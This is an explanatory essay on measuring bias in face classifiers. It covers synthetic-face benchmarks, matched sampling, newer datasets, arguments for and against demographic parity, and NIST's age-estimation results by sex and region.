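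### Changing one attribute at a time

Editing real photographs works for skin tone but is much harder for hair or gender. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, therefore generated the faces themselves. Their method has six steps:

1. Generate 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face, and have paid annotators rate each face for gender, skin colour, hair length, age, make-up, facial hair and smiling.
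2. For each attribute, fit a linear model that predicts the rating from the numbers. The model supplies a direction, and moving the numbers along it changes that attribute.
3. Adjust the directions. Moving towards shorter hair also made faces look more masculine, so the researchers replaced each direction with one at right angles to the original directions of all the other attributes.
4. Build 1,000 grids of eight related faces, which combine lighter or darker skin, short or medium hair, and a male or female appearance.
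5. Have five annotators rate every new image on each attribute, and treat their ratings as the truth, whatever the generator was supposed to produce. Remove faces that look fake or ambiguous, then children and teenagers. This left 5,335 of the 8,000 images.
6. Run the gender classifiers and compare their error rates.

The two rounds of rating required about 520,000 annotations. At 1.2 cents each, they cost roughly $6,200, and collecting them took about ten hours.

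Because the grids were not perfect, the last step also includes a regression that adjusts for the remaining differences between images:

log(P(error)/P(no error)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

Each x is 1 if the image is in a certain category, such as "short hair", and 0 otherwise. Each β estimates how much that category changes the log odds of an error when the other categories stay the same. Balakrishnan and colleagues list three conditions for reading β as a causal effect. The equation must fit reasonably well, include every relevant attribute, and leave out attributes that are effects of the one under study.

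One of the two networks tested was trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace. On a copy of the parliament portraits, both made by far the most errors on darker-skinned women, as the commercial products had. On the generated faces, both made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on long-haired ones. Skin colour had no consistent effect. In the regression, facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all had significant effects, but skin colour had a negligible one.

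Tests on the portraits suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training data, while tests on the generated faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, along with more children and possibly more older people.

Balakrishnan and colleagues think the portraits are misleading because hair length, skin colour and gender are correlated in them. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that the gap remains within hair categories and on cropped faces. One possible reason is that the two teams defined short hair differently. Muthukumar and colleagues counted 46 percent of the lighter women as short-haired, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues found almost no light-skinned women with short hair in the same kind of portraits. The first team's "short" must include hair that the second team would call longer. If the darker women in that category had the shortest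 hair, dividing the portraits into "short" and "long" did not hold hair length fixed. That would not explain the gap on cropped faces, though, so hair is probably not the whole explanation.

Both results are compatible with the findings of *Gender Shades*. The commercial products misclassified between a fifth and a third of the darker women in the portraits. Even if short hair caused many of those errors, darker-skinned women would still be misclassified more often wherever they wear their hair short more often than lighter-skinned women. Tests on generated faces address the narrower question of whether changing skin tone alone would change the classifier's output.

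Balakrishnan and colleagues also claim that their measurements are a property of the classifier, valid for any population, which is too strong when attributes interact. In the hair table above, short hair is associated with a loss of 17 points for darker women and 9.5 points for lighter women, so its average effect depends on the proportion of each group in the population. Balakrishnan and colleagues' results show a similar interaction between age and gender.

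### Matching real photographs

Researchers can also hold third variables fixed using real photographs. *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding* (Singh, Balakrishnan and Perona, 2021) used a generator only to measure how similar two faces are. The researchers started with 30,000 high-resolution photographs from CelebA and searched for the numbers that would make StyleGAN2 reproduce each one. They then paired women with men whose numbers were close and whose faces a face-recognition program also rated as similar. The test that followed required a second photograph of each person, and the final sample had 500 images of women and 500 of men.

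Matching made the two groups much more alike in age, race and smiling, although the procedure used no labels for these attributes. The groups still differed in make-up, because hardly any of the men wear it.

Singh and colleagues then tested three face-recognition networks, which should extract similar features from two photographs of the same person. In all three, the features were on average further apart for photographs of the same woman than for photographs of the same man. This difference was larger in the matched sample than in the full dataset. Third variables had apparently hidden part of the gap, so holding them fixed doesn't always make a classifier look fairer.

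Matching removes most of the data. In a second version, the researchers used StyleGAN2's numbers to predict how likely each person was to be a man, then paired women and men whose predicted probabilities differed by no more than 0.1. Because the prediction was right about 98 percent of the time, few women had a male counterpart, and only 1,210 images remained, 4 percent of the total. The results apply to men and women who resemble each other, and the gap could be different for everyone else.

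### A synthetic test for face recognition

Face recognition is harder to test with generated faces, because there is no real person behind the pictures to settle whether two of them show the same face. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) relied on human judgements of whether the faces matched. They generated six versions of each of 100 starting faces, with one man and one woman for each of three apparent races (White, Black and East Asian). They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of every version in the same way, producing 10,200 images.

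The researchers combined the images into 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 pairs meant to show two different people of the same race and gender. Nine annotators rated each pair. To decide whether a pair counted as a match, the researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the other five.

All three recognition networks tested had the lowest error rates on White faces. Other differences between groups depended on the conditions. One network did much worse on Black women when the pose changed, and all three did worst on Black men when the age changed.

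The generator might produce less varied Black and East Asian faces, so that different synthetic people in those groups really do look more alike. The human ratings are some evidence against this, because annotators found pairs about equally similar in all six groups. But Liang and colleagues couldn't ensure that the annotators came from different parts of the world, and people tend to be better at telling apart faces from their own group.

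Another weakness of the method is that Liang and colleagues found the directions for race and gender by labelling 100,000 generated faces with a classifier trained on FairFace. Balakrishnan and colleagues had avoided classifiers at this step because any associations a classifier had learned could carry over into the generated faces. As described earlier, the FairFace model's race labels disagreed with human judgement for many groups, and a change in "race" here means whatever change alters that model's label.

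### Newer audits and datasets

Some recent work sorts unaltered photographs into narrower groups. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, tested gender classifiers on groups defined by combinations of race, age, lighting, image quality and accessories. For FairFace and UTKFace, they estimated lighting from average brightness and quality from sharpness, and divided each into low, medium and high.

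| Dataset, ResNet-50 network | Overall accuracy | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 92.3% | 65.9% | 26.4 points |
| FairFace | 92.8% | 71.7% | 21.0 points |
| CelebA | 98.9% | 91.4% | 7.5 points |

The worst groups are probably very small. Aslam and colleagues excluded groups below a minimum size but don't say what it was. The smallest group that could produce an accuracy of 65.91 percent has 44 images, 29 of them classified correctly. With 44 images, the margin of error is 14 points. Picking the worst of many groups also inflates the gap. Among 100 equally accurate groups of this size, the worst would typically score only about 80 percent. The gap on UTKFace is too large to be due to chance alone, but its true size could be well below 26 points.

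A method can produce a smaller gap between groups and still be less accurate for the worst-off group. Training with Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the largest errors, reduced the UTKFace gap to 16.7 points, while giving rare groups more weight reduced it to 18.5 points. But giving rare groups more weight led to higher accuracy both overall (92.7 percent compared with 89.4 percent) and in the worst-off group (74.2 percent compared with 72.7 percent).

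Visual style can also act as a third variable. In *Face4FairShifts*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled 100,000 photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches, each with 42 yes/no labels. They found that the ties between labels and groups vary by style. This variation is useful for studying whether fairness carries over to new kinds of images, but it makes a change in parity hard to interpret. If a network's parity gap between men and women grows when it moves from photographs to sketches, the cause could be the drawing style, a different base-rate gap or a different mix of people, since the photographs show CelebA's celebrities and most of the sketches come from web searches.

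Lin and colleagues treat larger parity gaps as a sign that their dataset is more challenging. When they pooled all four styles, predicted age and compared results by gender, five fairness methods had parity gaps between 0.071 and 0.092. Without knowing the base-rate gap between genders, we can't tell how much of these parity gaps a perfect classifier would also have.

Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, generated about 150,000 images of 15,000 invented people, nearly balanced on age, race and gender. They intend the dataset mainly for training. If used for testing, it would still leave third variables uncontrolled and would add another, the setting, which varies with age because the researchers chose scene captions to suit each person's age. They also acknowledge that combinations of attributes that were rare in their generator's training data may come out less varied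 or less realistic, so image quality could also differ between groups.

Karpukhin and colleagues' evidence that balanced data makes face recognition fairer is also confounded. On a test set balanced by race and gender, the accuracy disparity between groups was 0.043 for a network trained on their dataset and 0.087 for one trained on Vec2Face, a rival synthetic dataset. But they used a deeper network and more training images (about 500,000, compared with about 300,000 for Vec2Face), and any of these differences could have contributed to the lower disparity.

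FHIBE, which Sony AI released in 2025, uses photographs of real people who consented and were paid. The participants stated their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and the dataset also records features such as hairstyle and lighting. These labels don't remove correlations between attributes, but they let researchers check many third variables directly. Sony's team found that some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", and traced part of the difference to their more varied hairstyles.

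### Can race or gender change alone?

Image generators learn associations from their training images, so changing one attribute of a generated face can change others too. When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened men's hair, StyleGAN2 sometimes added a beard, which may be why long hair didn't seem to cause more errors on men. When they changed dark-skinned men into women, it tended to add earrings. They argue that researchers can label and adjust for any such side effect once they notice it. They did this for beards, but they noticed the earrings only after the annotation was complete, so the published estimates don't account for earrings.

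Using human ratings as the truth helps with some of these problems but changes what counts as an error. If shorter hair leads annotators to see a face as male, the correct label becomes male too, and if they can't agree, the image is excluded. The experiment therefore measures how much more the classifier depends on hair than people do. That is a sensible standard for a program meant to reproduce a casual observer's judgement, but it is less suitable for judging whether the program gets a real short-haired woman's gender right.

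A deeper objection is that it may not make sense to change "gender" or "race" alone. Skin tone is a physical property that an editor can adjust, but race as people perceive it also involves face shape, hair and often style of dress. Perceived gender involves hair, make-up and jewellery. If a researcher holds those features fixed, whatever still varies may not be gender, but letting them vary changes many things at once. The third condition for the regression has the same problem. If women wear make-up because of social expectations about gender, adjusting for make-up removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure.

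One reply is to ask only about specific features, such as skin tone or hair length, rather than the broad categories. This is usually enough for an engineer who wants to know which training images to add. Another is to treat the experiment as a test of signals. In well-known studies of hiring, researchers sent out job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. They could measure how employers reacted to a name that suggested a race without changing anyone's race. A generated face can likewise test how a classifier responds to features that make observers see a woman.

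The second reply works only if researchers state which features they changed and which they held fixed, because the choice affects the result. In the parliament portraits, for example, holding hair length fixed shrank the gap between lighter and darker women by about a fifth.

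## When is demographic parity the right thing to ask of a face classifier?

Demographic parity ignores the true labels, so a perfect classifier can fail it, which critics consider a serious flaw. Supporters reply that ignoring the labels is an advantage because they may be wrong or prejudiced. Both sides mostly argue about loans, jobs and university places. How well their arguments apply to a face classifier depends on whether it predicts a fact, predicts somebody's judgement or is used to decide what a person gets.

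### The case for parity

*Machine learning fairness notions* considers demographic parity suitable when flawed or biased measurement has made the label untrustworthy. Many labels are open to this problem because they record an opinion. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) gives the example of hiring, where it is hard to define what an employer is looking for, let alone measure it, so the recorded outcome is a rough approximation that may include the recorder's personal beliefs.

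Demographic parity can help when annotators judge men and women by different standards. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women meet the standard of attractiveness that annotators apply to men, but the annotators also label another ten women "attractive".

| Classifier | Men called attractive | Women called attractive | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies one standard to everyone | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0.20 |
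| Copies the annotators | 40 | 50 | 0.10 | 0 |

Equalized odds favours the classifier that copies the double standard, because it treats the labels as correct. Demographic parity favours the one that applies a common standard, but that ranking is right here only because equal numbers of men and women met the common standard.

Another argument for parity is that it is measured by who receives an outcome. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Fairness Through Awareness* that it neutralises "redundant encodings", which are features that reveal a person's group even without the group label. Photographs contain many of these. A network can infer gender from a face, so withholding the gender label does little, but a rule about outcomes still applies.

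Dwork and colleagues also describe a case for insisting on parity. Suppose a lender shows a good loan offer to people with high credit scores and a worse one to everyone else, and nearly all members of a minority have low scores. A hostile lender could replace the worse offer with an insulting message, which would drive away most of the minority while keeping most of the majority, even though the lender treats people with similar scores alike.

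Their remedy, "fair affirmative action", requires parity between the groups and treats similar people similarly within each group. One argument for it is that scores may miss potential that people couldn't develop for lack of equal access to resources. On this view, the strongest members of the minority should count as similar to the strongest members of the majority, even if their scores are lower.

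*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) calls demographic parity a "non-conservative criterion" because it often forces a change in the status quo. For people who think the status quo is unjust, this is the reason to use parity.

### The case against

Dwork and colleagues nevertheless reject parity as a general definition of fairness. An employer could pass a parity audit by interviewing enough minority candidates without trying to invite the best ones, then cite their poor interview results to justify further discrimination. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes an advertiser who shows an offer to equal shares of white and minority users, but picks white users who want the product and minority users who can't afford it.

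Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) add in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a classifier can meet demographic parity by selecting accurately in one group and at random in another, and that this can happen without malice when there is little training data on one group. Suppose 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are over 35. A classifier picks exactly the 30 men over 35, but it has learned nothing about women and picks 30 women at random. The parity gap is zero, but on average the classifier picks only nine of the 30 women over 35. The equalized odds gap is about 0.70.

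Their other objection is that parity rules out the perfect classifier when base rates differ. In their example of predicting who will default on a loan, they write that a perfect prediction "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) sums up the two objections by calling parity both too weak and too strong.

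Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives companies a reason to collect better data, because it becomes easier to satisfy as a classifier becomes more accurate. Demographic parity has the opposite effect when base rates differ between groups, because a more accurate classifier has to change more of its correct answers to satisfy it.

These arguments are strong if the label is the actual outcome, as it more or less is for loan defaults, but much weaker if the label is an annotator's opinion. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) states explicitly that there is no intuitive reason to rule out the perfect predictor if the dependence between label and group is "unobjectionable".

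Neither demographic parity nor equalized odds can distinguish an acceptable cause of the tie between label and group from an unacceptable one. The number of faces with each combination of label and group doesn't show why the two are tied, and Hardt and colleagues prove that adding the classifier's predictions doesn't always help.

### Facts, such as being over 30

Predicting someone's age doesn't give or deny them anything, and labelling a man over 30 as "30 or under" is an error. Demographic parity would have the classifier label the same share of each group "over 30", which is a reasonable goal only if the groups contain equal shares of people over 30.

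Dwork and colleagues proved that if a classifier treats similar people similarly, its parity gap is limited by how far apart the two groups are. For an age classifier, "similar" can mean close in age. Suppose the chance of the answer "over 30" may differ by at most 2 percentage points for each year between two people's ages, and every man in the dataset can be paired with a woman exactly five years younger. The parity gap between men and women can then be at most 5 × 2 = 10 points. If both groups have the same distribution of ages, the gap must be zero.

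So when ages match, parity follows from treating people of the same age alike, and there is no need to demand it separately.

When two groups have matching ages, you can also test a classifier without individual age labels. If it called 10 percent of the girls and 2 percent of the boys in one school year "over 25", it would be wrong about the girls more often.

The argument about untrustworthy labels is somewhat persuasive for UTKFace, where an age-estimation program may have underestimated women's ages. But enforcing parity would be a poor correction, because it would remove the whole 17-point difference in base rates, however much of it labelling errors caused.

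### Judgements, such as "attractive"

A model that perfectly reproduced CelebA's "attractive" labels would have an equalized odds gap of zero and a parity gap of 40 points. Parity is the more informative metric here because it at least reveals a difference between groups that needs explaining.

As with "young", casting, make-up and a double standard among the annotators could all contribute, so prejudice may be only part of the explanation, or none of it. To separate these causes, researchers would need new evidence, such as ratings of the same faces by different panels, or of the same people with and without make-up.

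Parity also does little to repair a prejudiced label, because it equalizes only the overall rates. A classifier could label 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women attractive while selecting men of all ages but only young women. Dwork and colleagues note that parity for a group doesn't imply parity for its subgroups.

There is also no objective fact about whether men and women are equally attractive, so labelling them attractive at equal rates can be justified only as a policy, not as the correct answer. For example, a magazine that used an attractiveness classifier to shortlist portraits might reasonably want to print as many men as women, even if the annotators had been fair.

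### Decisions that grant or deny something

If a positive answer gets someone a job interview or access to a website, the groups to compare should come from the people who face that decision, and a face dataset rarely resembles them. The table shows results for the age classifier from the example with 200 invented faces when it is used on two imaginary websites that admit people over 35, with its error rates for each sex unchanged.

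| Where the classifier runs | Men over 35 | Women over 35 | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 60% | 30% | 65% | 31% |
| Website where ages are equal | 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 45% |
| Website where women are older | 30% | 60% | 42.5% | 52% |

The parity gap is 34 points on the test set and 12.5 points on the first website. On the second website it is 9.5 points in the other direction, so the test-set gap can't be used to predict even which group will be admitted more often.

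Legal thresholds have the same limitation. According to *Ethical Adversaries* (2020), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses an "80% rule", under which employment decisions can count as having a disparate impact only if one group's selection rate is at most 0.8 times the other's. On UTKFace, a perfect "over 35" classifier would give a ratio of 0.62 between women and men. But UTKFace isn't a pool of applicants, and if the women and men applying had the same age distribution, the same classifier would give a ratio of 1.

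Even with the right population, evaluators have to decide whether the criterion is legitimate. If the law sets a minimum age, a difference in visitors' ages justifies a difference in admission rates. But an employer who wants only people who look under 35 is discriminating by age, and a classifier that applied this criterion perfectly would still satisfy equalized odds.

A positive prediction can be bad for the person who receives it. *State of the Art in Fair ML* points out that the positive class could be a rejection, in which case the group with the higher positive rate is worse off.

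### Age checks by face scan

Age checks are a good test of these arguments because they turn a factual label into a decision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continually evaluates programs that estimate age from a photograph. Its report, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024; updated August 2025), covers 33 algorithms and about 11 million photographs. The results below are for portraits taken in US immigration offices, with ages calculated from full dates of birth, so the worry about prejudiced labels hardly applies.

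Since age estimates are often several years off, a common rule for an age limit of 18 is "Challenge 25". People whose estimated age is 25 or older pass, and everyone else has to prove their age another way. A false positive is a minor who passes, and a false negative is an adult who gets challenged. NIST measures both by sex, by single year of age and by six regions of birth, which serve as a proxy for ethnicity. The table shows the share of 17-year-olds who would pass, for three of the algorithms.

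| Region of birth | Regula: girls | Regula: boys | Yoti (3rd entry): girls | Yoti (3rd entry): boys | Neurotechnology (2nd entry): girls | Neurotechnology (2nd entry): boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 7% | 0.3% | 11% | 1.2% | 8% | 12% |
| West Africa | 9% | 3% | 14% | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| East Asia | 1.3% | 0.2% | 12% | 2.0% | 26% | 37% |
| South East Asia | 2% | 1.1% | 14% | 3% | 23% | 26% |
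| South Asia | 3% | 0.7% | 12% | 1.6% | 13% | 20% |
| Eastern Europe | 2% | 0% | 5% | 0.6% | 14% | 6% |

Across the regions, Yoti's algorithm would let through an average of 11 percent of the girls and 2 percent of the boys. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, although some groups are small. Regula's 9 percent for West African girls, for example, has a margin of error of about 3 points. For 30 of the 33 algorithms, girls aged 14 to 17 were more likely to pass than boys. A higher positive rate is a disadvantage here because the check fails to protect the girls who pass.

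In this table, demographic parity and a comparison of false positive rates are the same, because everyone is 17. The base rate is therefore zero in every group, and every positive answer is an error. The two measures would differ only if the table combined people of different ages, and a parity gap would then be harder to interpret. For example, the first algorithm submitted by the company ROC passes 10.3 percent of 17-year-olds and 29.5 percent of 20-year-olds. Even if these rates were the same for men and women, the algorithm would pass 26 percent of the men and 14 percent of the women on a website where 80 percent of the men were 20 and the rest 17, and the women had the opposite mix.

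The operator of that website might still want to know that more women have to show identification, because showing it is a burden. An operator who doesn't know visitors' ages may have nothing else to monitor. But anyone who has NIST's rates for each age and knows the visitors' ages can calculate the parity gap, whereas no one can calculate the error rates from the gap alone.

Hanaoka and colleagues warn that "imbalance matters" even for false positive rates, since 14-year-olds pass much less often than 17-year-olds. They therefore also report a weighted average called "ineffectiveness", which is meant to count older teenagers more because they are more likely to try to get past a check. However, the weights appear to be reversed in the published figures. The published value for ROC's first algorithm is 3.0 percent, which matches a calculation that gives 14-year-olds 64 percent of the weight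 and 17-year-olds 3 percent. The printed formula also reverses the weights. With the intended weights, the value would be about 8.5 percent.

The reversal also changes rankings. ROC's second entry has a better published score than the Czech Technical University's third entry, 1.2 percent against 1.7. With the intended weights, ROC's entry would be worse, at about 5.3 percent against 4.2. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports that rankings in NIST's more recent results shift with the age weighting, demographics, image resolution and age threshold.

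NIST's companion measure, "inconvenience", is the share of adults who get challenged, averaged over ages 18 to 71. A program that estimated every age perfectly would challenge everyone from 18 to 24, or seven of the 54 ages, and score 13.0 percent. As with parity, a score better than a perfect program's is a sign of errors. Viante.AI's algorithm has the best published score, 3.6 percent, because it overestimates young people's ages, and it also lets 37 percent of 17-year-olds through.

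NIST uses the Gini coefficient to summarise differences in error rates between regions. It is 0 if all groups have the same error rate, and 1 if all the errors fall on one group. Among 17-year-old boys, Idemia's second entry has the highest coefficient, 0.75, but it wrongly passes only 0 to 3 percent of each regional group. The algorithm from Hangzhuo AIlu has one of the lowest, 0.15, because its errors are more evenly spread, but it wrongly passes far more boys in every group, between 34 and 68 percent.

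NIST still reports these measures. NIST (2026), a report card for an algorithm submitted in April 2026, lists the average error in years and both error rates, with comparisons by age, sex and region of birth, and the Gini coefficient. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, differences between groups are shrinking among the newest algorithms. But the Onfido algorithm, new in May 2026, had a false negative rate of 6.0 percent for women and 12.8 percent for men. An operator can act on those two numbers, for instance by adjusting the threshold or choosing another supplier. A parity gap wouldn't show whether the men were challenged more often because of errors or because they were younger.

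### Parity as a technical exercise

Papers that propose new training methods often use demographic parity without arguing that equal rates are desirable for their task. *Ethical Adversaries* measures parity and equal opportunity because they are among "the most popular and representative measures". It acknowledges that parity has critics.

One could defend this practice as a technical exercise, in which the dataset stands in for an application where someone has a good reason to want equal rates. The experiment then tests whether a method can meet the equal-rates constraint and how much accuracy it loses. Both are legitimate questions, and researchers can answer them on UTKFace as well as on any other dataset.

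To give men and women equal rates of "over 35" labels across the whole of UTKFace with as few errors as possible, a perfect classifier's answers would have to be changed for about 1,928 younger women. That is 8.1 percent of all faces, so no method can close the gap completely with an accuracy above 91.9 percent. If one method reaches a gap of zero with 80 percent accuracy and another does so with 78 percent on the same images, the first is better at this task. The magazine that wants equal numbers of men and women could use this comparison to choose a method.

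Methods have to be compared at the same parity gap, since a method can always reduce its gap by making more mistakes. A method that does well in this exercise doesn't necessarily treat people more fairly. Separate thresholds for men and women, as in *FairBayes*, may be acceptable for balancing the magazine's pages. In an age check, they would require some adults to show identification because of their sex.
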